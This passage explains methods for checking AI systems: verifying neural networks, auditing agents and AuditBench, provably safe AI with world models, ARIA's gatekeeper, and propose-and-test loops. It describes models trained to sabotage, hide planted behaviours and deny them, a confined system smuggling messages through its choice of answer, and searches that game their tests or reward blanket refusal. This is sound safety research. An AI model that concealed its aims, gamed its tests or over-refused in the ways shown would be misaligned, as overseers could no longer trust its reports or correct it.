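Both halves satisfy the property and together cover every case, so the proof is complete. This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier calculates bounds, sets aside the parts it has proved, splits the others and repeats. It also searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

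The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. In the tiny network, n equal pieces give bounds of −1/n and 1/n, so proving by repeated halving that the output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 takes 16 pieces. Splitting five inputs that finely would take 16^5 pieces, or about a million. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

Better verifiers avoid much of this work by tracking how units depend on the input. If the verifier records that both units equal h, it can subtract one from the other and get exactly 0 without splitting. Real networks are harder to verify because they aren't linear. For example, a common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the input could be negative or positive, no single straight line describes the unit exactly, but the verifier can split on the unit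 and treat the two cases separately. Twenty such units could produce up to 2^20 cases, again about a million, although a good verifier rules out most of them early.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In July 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with bounds that track dependence on the input. It settled 3,164 problems, or about 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

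The networks and properties varied widely.

| Task | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice is right in specified situations |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same class |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label |
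| Classifying photographs with VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

VGG16 was the largest network, but only 18 problems involved it, and some of those allowed very few pixels to change. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

The small transformers are more relevant here because language models are also transformers. The designers gave the small transformers only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. These networks classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, has more than two million times as many parameters as the larger of the two transformers and about 1,300 times as many as VGG16.

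Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. Six image classifiers were trained with some of the best current methods for this. The two trained on the TinyImageNet dataset labelled only 41% to 42% of the images correctly. Across all six, α,β-CROWN still failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

The sentence classifiers show how verification might help with a language model despite these limits. One of them recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A larger model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes those numbers as input. Ladner and colleagues note that such networks could screen what goes into a larger system. But the proof covers only a region around rewordings that the researchers generated, and another way of asking the same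 question could fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the larger model.

Even a verifier that could handle a frontier model would need a specification, and "the model never helps someone build a weapon" is much harder to write in mathematics than "the label stays the same".

#### Errors in the verifiers

The verifiers make mistakes too. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one for the winner. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check because the competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that a separate checker could confirm. The organisers hope to require them eventually. For now, they usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some problems also have known answers or hidden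 counterexamples to catch faulty tools.

Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. An input very close to the limit may therefore break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround addressed a problem that arose in practice when parts of one calculation used different precision and gave different results for which token was most probable.

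Claude Code wrote almost all of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, mostly using the general model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. This resembles Barstad's plan to have a general system write the checking programs. But Claude was presumably not trying to sabotage the verifier, so the result does not show that people would catch a general system that was trying to.

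### AI agents that audit trained models

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so developers run alignment audits, which search a trained model for hidden or unintended behaviour. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, audits take people a long time, and they can't easily tell whether they have caught everything. AI agents can now do part of the work. In such audits, both the reviewer and the system it reviews are general models, and only the reviewer's task is narrow.

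*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks et al., 2025) describes three agents that Anthropic used to help audit Claude 4. The first investigates a model freely, using conversation, data analysis and tools that examine the model's internal activity. According to an unofficial summary of the work, this agent succeeded 13% of the time in an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden goal and the agent tries to find it. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and according to Marks et al. it found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

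In January 2026, Anthropic tested its full auditing process on five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage the company. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

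#### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in which the models did have training in concealment. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations or artificial documents. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour when asked. Using all four combinations of methods for each of the 14 behaviours gave 56 models.

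An investigating agent questioned each model, kept a log of its observations and listed up to ten behaviours that the model might be hiding. Another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in total.

The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the two best tools. Those tools use a second model to write many varied prompts, run them on the model under investigation and give the agent the results. One of the tools exposed a model that lavished praise on Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. The tool had that model write messages a user might send, and some began by claiming to come from an Anthropic researcher. When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with effusive praise.

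Tools that examine a model's internals gave mixed results. The best was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about a network's internal activity. It raised the success rate for finding opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models, but its answers were sometimes too vague to help. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal activity into features that people can label. On a model that opposed regulation, it listed features such as "AI governance and oversight" even for generic prompts, which helped the agent decide what to investigate.

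A tool could reveal a behaviour that the agent using it failed to identify. Agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and mistook it for an accident. A developer who tests an auditing tool on its own may therefore overestimate how much it will help.

The scoring was generous in that it counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, so a successful agent could still give a developer nine false alarms. The success rate also does not measure how many behaviours the agent would report in a model with nothing planted in it.

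Developers also can't rerun the agent until it succeeds, because the 37% is an average over behaviours it finds very reliably, such as flattery, and others it almost never finds. More ordinary conversation won't reveal a behaviour that such conversation never triggers.

### Planted and natural faults

Researchers plant faults so that they can count the ones an agent misses. An agent's success on planted faults may be a poor guide to its success on faults that arise by themselves during training, which could be easier or harder to find.

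Planted faults may be easier to find because researchers plant faults they have already thought of and build their tools with the same faults in mind. The planting can also leave traces. Before AuditBench models were trained to conceal their planted behaviour, those trained on documents admitted it on about 51% of prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. Concealment training cut the document-trained models' admissions to about 2%, but they were still much easier to audit than the conversation-trained models. A fault that emerged gradually from trillions of words of ordinary training data might leave no such trace.

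On the other hand, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones because researchers deliberately hide them. Nobody trains a commercial model to deny that it flatters people, and a natural tendency to flatter would probably appear in many conversations, where millions of users could notice it, as users noticed Anthropic's serving faults. This argument does not apply to a model that hides its aims on purpose. AuditBench models learned to deny one behaviour when asked, which is much simpler than planning around an investigation.

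Results in AuditBench depended heavily on how the faults were planted, and nobody knows which method, if any, produces faults like natural ones. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating what share of real faults an audit would find.

Auditing agents have found natural faults too. The agent that holds parallel conversations found several behaviours that Anthropic reported when it released Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into blissful spiritual talk. Anthropic also used auditing agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used them in a joint exercise with OpenAI to look for reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. As with ordinary software, nobody knows how many faults these models contain. Developers could roughly estimate the share that agents find by keeping old models and testing whether current agents, without being told what to look for, find the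 faults that users reported after release.

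## Checking a design against a model of the world

Proofs about programs and networks cover what a system outputs, but whether an output does harm depends on what happens next. An instruction to fill a tank is safe if the tank has room and dangerous if it is nearly full. To prove anything about an output's effects, a reviewer needs a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings.

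In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) built a framework for AI safety around models of the world. They think testing alone can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems, because test results carry over only if conditions stay similar. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, then become less safe as other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

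### The three parts of a guarantee

The framework combines a world model, a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. A general AI system could do the difficult search for a proof, since a small conventional program can check the result.

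A simple guarantee of this kind looks like this:

P(s_t ∈ H for some t ≤ T | π, m) ≤ δ, for every m in M

- P is a probability.
- s_t is the state of the world at time t.
- H is the set of harmful states, and ∈ means "is in".
- T is the length of time the guarantee covers.
- π is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed.
- m is one world model, and M is the set of all the models the designers consider possible.
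- δ is the highest probability of harm that people have agreed to accept.

The chance that the world reaches a harmful state within the stated time is at most δ, whichever of the models is right.

Designers need a set of models because they can't put a probability on everything. For example, they may have no good estimate of how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road. They can instead include in the set every behaviour they consider possible, and the guarantee has to hold for each one.

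### Weaker and stronger versions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each column below has its own scale, so level 4 in one column does not correspond to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
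| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot inspect | The intuitions of a group of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, compared with ones people have made | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
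| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks define some human concepts | Fuzzing based on outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
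| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every situation | The same search, starting where failure is most likely |
| 8 | | | A search that shows how much it has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. But a strong verifier cannot make up for an inaccurate world model, because even a perfect proof would show only that the system is safe in that model.

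One system can mix levels. Its designers might have an excellent model of its motors and a poor one of the people around it.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a controller must keep a tank below 100 litres. It reads the level once a minute. If the level is 80 litres or more, it opens a drain that removes 10 litres a minute, and otherwise it keeps the drain closed. The world model assumes that no more than 8 litres a minute flow in, that the sensor is accurate and that the drain works.

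If the tank starts below 88 litres, there are two cases.

- Below 80 litres, the drain stays closed and the tank gains at most 8 litres in the next minute, so it stays below 88.
- Between 80 and 88 litres, the drain removes 10 litres while at most 8 flow in, so the level falls by at least 2.

Either way, the tank is below 88 litres at the next reading, so the same argument applies to every later minute and the tank never reaches 100 litres. In the formula, H is the set of levels of 100 litres or more, and the guarantee holds with δ = 0 for any T.

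Now suppose somebody paves the land upstream, and a storm sends in 12 litres a minute. A tank just under 80 litres gains 12 litres before the next reading. The controller then opens the drain, but the level still rises by 2 litres a minute and passes 100 litres a little over five minutes after the storm began. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because every step follows from the assumption about inflow, but that assumption is no longer true.

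The engineers could instead estimate a 1% chance each year that inflow will exceed 8 litres a minute. The chance of an overflow within a year would then be at most 1%, so δ = 0.01. But if they based the estimate on rainfall and flow records from before the paving, the real chance might be 10%.

Small errors in a world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability is only about 37% after 1,000 steps, which take less than 17 hours at one step a minute. A 99% guarantee over the same period would require an error rate of at most about 1 in 100,000.

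They therefore recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the system is running, and having a backup ready. A flow meter on the tank could close the inlet whenever inflow exceeds 8 litres a minute. Switching off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, would need a second controller that could bring it to a stop somewhere safe. The backup also needs a guarantee based on weaker assumptions than the main system's.

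### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend their framework alongside other safety research and accept that there may be other ways to get guarantees. The year before, two of them, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that building general AI to meet proven requirements is the only way to guarantee that people can control it.

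They start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do the impossible. They think a hostile superintelligence will very probably find and exploit the weaknesses of any system that has no proof of safety. They conclude that people should run only software that comes with a proof that it meets agreed rules.

Hardware would enforce this. A processor would run only software that had a valid proof, and machines such as drones would check each action against a formal rule before taking it. Suppose terrorists want AI to help them design and spread a virus. They would have to defeat every stage, because the design software would produce only what it could prove safe for people, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require their own proof.

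Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they would use the networks mainly to discover useful methods. Other AI tools would then rewrite those methods as conventional programs with proofs. Tegmark later described what he called a toy example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers.

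The "only path" claim is strongest if "control" means guaranteed control, since a guarantee needs something like a proof. But it doesn't follow that a useful proof exists for general AI, or that every method without one is too dangerous to use. Tegmark said in the same talk that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. Drug companies get their figures from trials on people, not from proofs, so the comparison supports requiring strong evidence more than requiring proof.

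### ARIA's gatekeeper

The largest attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. For a power grid, the process might go roughly as follows.

1. Grid engineers and a general AI system write a world model of the grid and a specification of safe operation.
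2. A general AI system, confined to a secure container, designs a controller and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The gatekeeper checks the proof, and only a controller that passes leaves the container.
4. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the grid's behaviour with the world model and switches to a backup if they differ too much.

The gatekeeper would be a narrow reviewer, and the product it let through would also be narrow. Nobody would have to prove that the general system was safe. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple compared that system to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a well-engineered vessel.

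#### How the programme changed

ARIA had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the specialised machine learning that this process needed, but it cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

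ARIA then dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems and focused its demonstrations on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally capable system without one. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

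In the revised plan of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with software. Dalrymple still thinks the original method is technically feasible, but he no longer expects governments and companies to agree to use it. In 2022 he estimated that the method would take five to ten years, and in 2026 he said it would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence.

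That May, ARIA also offered £20 million to fund verified security software and attacks on it. Possible targets include the software that runs trained AI models. Under the call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), each team works in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to attack it and one to review the results. ARIA included the attacks because a specification may be incomplete, and the assumptions behind a proof may fail in use. The proofs will not cover attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or compromise suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks on the code itself account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

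#### What it has delivered

By mid-2026 the programme had produced mostly theory. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that people could not yet try any world-modelling tool. He expected a mathematical account of world modelling, hundreds of pages long, in September, and useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme finishes. Programmers had started work on a proof assistant that also serves as a shared database, so that many AI agents can work on one large proof.

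One team studying supply chains for medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. In autumn 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for applicants invited more proposals for security software but did not yet name the teams chosen in the first round. ARIA had not reported a gatekeeper controlling any real system, so there was no operating record by which to judge the idea.

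### Defining harm

A tank has an obvious harmful state, but many systems do not. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything in the listener's life. A rule against advice the chatbot *believes* to be harmful needs a less detailed world model, but checking it requires a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs.

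They suggest a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default score for what people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a medical system recommends a drug that leaves a patient at 0.5, when a different drug would have left them at 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if the default is only 0.4 because most patients with this disease do badly. The definition is exact, but people still have to agree on the scores and the default, and the world model has to predict what the other drug would have done.

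Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so this difficulty is not specific to theirs. That is a reasonable defence when comparing their approach with others, but it doesn't make the specification more accurate. An error in the specification may also matter more when a powerful system is searching for the best plan the rules allow. AI could help improve specifications by criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict.

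The gap can be very large in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic said that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what all human DNA does. Defenders of formal methods can seek a weaker guarantee, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably refuses certain listed pathogens, although it might still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Dalrymple would avoid the biological question by verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks, which would help against many pathogens.

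He would also give a confined superintelligence only problems with exactly one correct answer. That would keep a hostile system from hiding a message in its choice among many acceptable answers, which Yudkowsky's provability oracle would allow. A request for a mask design might specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. The system would have to prove that only one design was best. It could still refuse to answer, and the best design could still be harmful in a way the criteria didn't cover.

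Dalrymple guesses that tasks like this produce 5% to 12% of GDP. That would be a very large market, but it would leave most of the economy to unrestricted systems. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verified tools are worth building but would not be competitive enough to replace generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that verification should take less work over time, because developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new system. That would help only with tasks people can specify.

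### Incomplete world models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with complete rules, software would struggle to get models and data about starting conditions that are accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. For example, a complete theory of chemistry would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous to a particular person, because that also depends on the state of their cells.

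The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), has the more basic worry that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems less pressing, because people are much more likely to get the inflow to a tank wrong than the laws of motion. As Dalrymple points out, physicists have tested their theories at energies and distances far beyond anything that affects a power station. A specification can also require the system to stay within the range where those theories work.

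Dalrymple also thinks critics misunderstand what a world model has to do. A model that cannot predict the weather in 15 years could still support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. If a model is too uncertain to support a useful limit of this kind, the verifier should fail to produce one. This works for uncertainty that the modellers have recognised, but not for something they have overlooked, as the tank's engineers overlooked paving.

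Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system could cause a catastrophe through a complicated plan only if it could predict the world well, so if such plans are possible, good world models should be too. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, and can choose the easiest to predict, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then challenge a figure such as "8 litres a minute" before anyone relies on it. This is an advantage over leaving assumptions buried in training data. Tests on the actual system, however, can expose a problem that no modeller thought to include.

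### From the proof to the machine

A proof covers a mathematical description of a machine, and only measurement can show that the installed machine matches it. The tank's 12-litre margin is enough for a sensor that reads up to 12 litres too low. But if the sensor sticks at 60 litres, the drain never opens, and a tank holding 60 litres can reach 100 in five minutes.

Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems through physical properties of the hardware, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to processors, sensors and memory, with some of these devices erasing their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. This would remove some ways to attack a system, but someone would still have to confirm that the factory built each chip as designed and that wear had not changed it.

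Engineers can include measured failure rates in the guarantee. Suppose tests suggest that the tank's sensor has a 0.2% chance of sticking in any year. The yearly chance of overflow is then at most 1.2%, the sum of this figure and the 1% chance of excessive inflow, whether or not the two failures are related. The addition is valid, but both percentages are estimates, and sensors may stick more often in a damp tank than they did in the laboratory.

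## AI tools that propose changes and test them

Some AI tools repair the faults they find, and others try to improve designs that have no known fault. Most work in a loop. An AI system proposes a change, and a separate program tests the result or checks a proof about it. If the change passes, or scores better than the current design, the loop keeps it. The AI system then reads the results and tries again.

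These tools can be useful even if most of their proposals are wrong. If one proposal in 100 is a real improvement and the test is reliable, 500 proposals should yield about five improvements. The quality of the test matters much more than the accuracy of the proposer, because the loop keeps any change that scores well, including changes that only exploit a weakness in the test.

### How a search exploits its test

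Suppose a company wants its language model to refuse more harmful requests. It scores each proposed change by the share of harmful test requests that the changed model refuses.

| Version of the model | Refuses harmful test requests (the score) | Answers harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests in new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Trained on varied harmful requests | 80% | 93% | 78% |
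| Trained to spot phrases common in the test | 92% | 94% | 61% |
| Trained to refuse almost everything | 99% | 3% | 99% |

The last version has the best score but is useless. If the company required every version to answer at least 90% of harmless requests, the phrase-spotting version would win, although it is hardly better than the original on requests with new wording. The company would have to measure the last column to see that varied training is the best change. A person who tries three ideas may never find phrase-spotting, but a search that tries hundreds probably will, even without any intent to cheat.

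A search that picks the highest-scoring proposal also favors lucky ones. Suppose 150 equally good proposals each get half the answers right on average, and each is tested on its own sample of 200 questions. A typical score will be off by about 3.5 percentage points, but the highest of the 150 scores will probably be about 9 points too high.

### Repairing code

Google DeepMind's CodeMender repairs security faults in ordinary software. It is a general system, built on Gemini models, that is used for a narrow task. It uses a debugger and a code browser to find the cause of a fault, then writes a patch and checks it with static analysis, fuzzing, conventional solvers and comparisons of the old and new program. Another language model looks for differences that might break something. If a check fails, CodeMender revises the patch.

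A test that only reruns the crashing input would be easy to exploit. In one case, the crash report showed a program writing past the end of its allotted memory, but the mistake was in how it kept track of nested elements in an XML file. A patch that enlarged the memory might have stopped that crash without fixing the mistake.

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes in six months, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the researchers or maintainers rejected, so the figure doesn't give a success rate.

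CodeMender can also change code that has no reported fault. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on memory boundaries. According to Popa and Flynn, these checks would have made it impossible to exploit a vulnerability that attackers once used against iPhones. Such a change can block a whole class of attacks, including those that use undiscovered faults.

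In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service. When OSS-Fuzz finds a crash, CodeMender receives the details and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the input that caused the crash, and still passes its functional tests. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google engineers will also review patches during the trial period. The integration covers only memory faults in C and C++ programs, where a crash gives the system a clear fault to fix.

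A proof is a stricter test than a set of sample inputs. AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, a programming language in which engineers write specifications alongside the code and an automatic prover tries to prove that the code meets them. Seven years earlier, AdaCore's chief product officer, Quentin Ochem, had proved some code for moving data in memory. The code was still correct, but newer versions of the prover search differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected repairing the proof to take several days, so he kept putting it off.

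Ochem (2026) eventually gave the job to a general AI agent, as he describes in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. The agent changed the proof hints, reran the prover, read which checks still failed and tried again. It finished in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover, with only a few suggestions from him. He then asked for a proof that needed less computation, and the agent cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

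This is one success, reported by a vendor, on a task unusually well suited to a loop of proposing and testing changes. The specification already existed, Ochem knew the code was correct, and the prover showed exactly where each attempt failed. Somebody still has to check that the agent has not weakened the specification.

### Checks that the proposer never sees

Developers can make a test harder to exploit by holding part of it back, because the proposer cannot tailor its work to a test it has never seen. The proposer uses one set of tests during the search, and other people or programs then apply a different set to the result.

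In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used fuzzing to judge programs written by AI agents. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, wrote new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. They wrote tests, then the code, and fresh agents audited the finished programs with static analysers and memory checkers. The researchers banned fuzzing from the security audit to reserve it for their own evaluation. If the agents had fuzzed their own programs, they would have repaired the faults the researchers meant to count, and a low count would have shown much less about the rest of the code.

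Fuzzing then exposed 24 distinct failures, 19 in the existing versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. This is a good result for the agents, but it covers only crashes and hangs. Some of the new programs avoided a crash by doing less. For example, the new version of tnftp, a file transfer program, avoided one fault partly because it silently discards accented letters and other non-English characters typed at its prompt.

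Missing features were a bigger problem, and the agents' own checks were poor at finding them. The new version of make, which builds software from source code, passed all of its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The new version of less, which displays text files, accepted eleven options but ignored them. Four audits missed this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

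The researchers found the gaps in `make` by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. The repairs took about another week. The builds were good tests because they weren't based on the agents' reading of the manual. But once the agents had repaired `make` until the builds succeeded, the builds were no longer an independent check. A held-back test loses its independence whenever its results guide later changes or help people choose between versions.

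### Improving components of AI systems

Repeatedly proposing and testing changes is suited to parts of an AI system that a program can measure quickly. For example, a search can time a new version of a training routine and compare its outputs with the old version's. It can also measure the size of a redesigned chip circuit and check that the circuit still computes the same function.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known system of this type. A language model proposes changes to algorithms and code, an automatic test scores each program, and an evolutionary search uses promising programs as starting points for further changes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists systems with reported gains, including AlphaEvolve on mathematical and computing tasks.

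Several other systems work on AI itself. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, and reported that the agents beat its human baseline. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents that modify their own code. It keeps new versions according to their scores on programming tests, while parts of the search process stay fixed. Keeping those parts fixed matters for safety because an agent that could rewrite its own test could easily raise its score.

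OpenAI made a larger claim in July 2026, when it said that its general model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical account of the models does not mention this.

Speed is relatively easy to score, but a faster routine may change the trained model in ways the score doesn't capture. For example, an agent could speed up a calculation by rounding more coarsely. The outputs might stay within the test's tolerance, so the search would count the change as a success even if it caused a silent training error of the kind TrainCheck looks for.

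### Training methods that reduce misbehaviour

The loop can also search for ways to make a model safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce known kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. Both the agents and the models they changed were general systems.

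The researchers picked ten failures that people had already studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly show:

- flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs
- complying with harmful requests in disguise
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
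- exploiting a proxy for the goal
- hiding uncertainty

All ten failures had tests that could produce a score, so they are a sample of the problems people can already measure, and the results may be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. For each failure, the researchers chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that scored neither too high nor too low on its tests, so that a good method had room to show an effect.

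#### The search and its score

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and submitted the code. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any of the test data.

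On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each benchmark, which favours balanced progress. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63 but have a geometric mean of 0.43, while three shares of 0.6 have a geometric mean of 0.6. A method that fails to improve the score on just one benchmark gets zero overall.

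Chen and colleagues also ran searches with a single benchmark. In one, a team of agents tried to stop a model from obeying hidden instructions. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used in the search. On two related benchmarks that were not used in the search, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

Other teams tried to make the model refuse harmful requests, and many of their methods made it refuse too much, like the last version in the invented example. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that exceeded a limit on refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that stayed within it. One model ended up answering only 6% of harmless requests, a result the search would have rewarded without the limit.

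#### Results on unseen tests

For each failure, the researchers held back one benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a new setting. They stored its data under a separate user account that the agents' account could not read. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the held-back benchmark.

The researchers then used the held-back benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a clean test of the ones they chose. They tested those methods again with Petri, an auditing agent that invents new conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much stronger evidence than the original scores, although a Claude model both conducted and judged the audits.

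Higher-ranked methods did not always do better in the audit. The untrained model scored 7.5 on deception, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7. The second half of the search may therefore have achieved very little, but the researchers compared only four methods for each of two failures.

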